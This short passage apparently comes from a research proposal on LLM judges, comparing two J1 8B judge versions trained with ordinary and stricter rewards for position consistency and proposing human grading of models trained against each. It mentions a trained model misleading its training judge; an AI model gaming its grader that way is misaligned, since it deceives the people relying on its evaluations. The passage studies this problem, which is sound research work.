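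The same design would suit two versions of J1's 8-billion-parameter judge that trained on both orders, one with the ordinary reward and one with the stricter reward. They are about equally accurate on PPE Correctness, but the version with the stricter reward flips its verdict less often when the responses are swapped. A researcher could use each judge to train the same model several times, then have people grade the trained models' responses, since a model that misleads its training judge may mislead other judges too.
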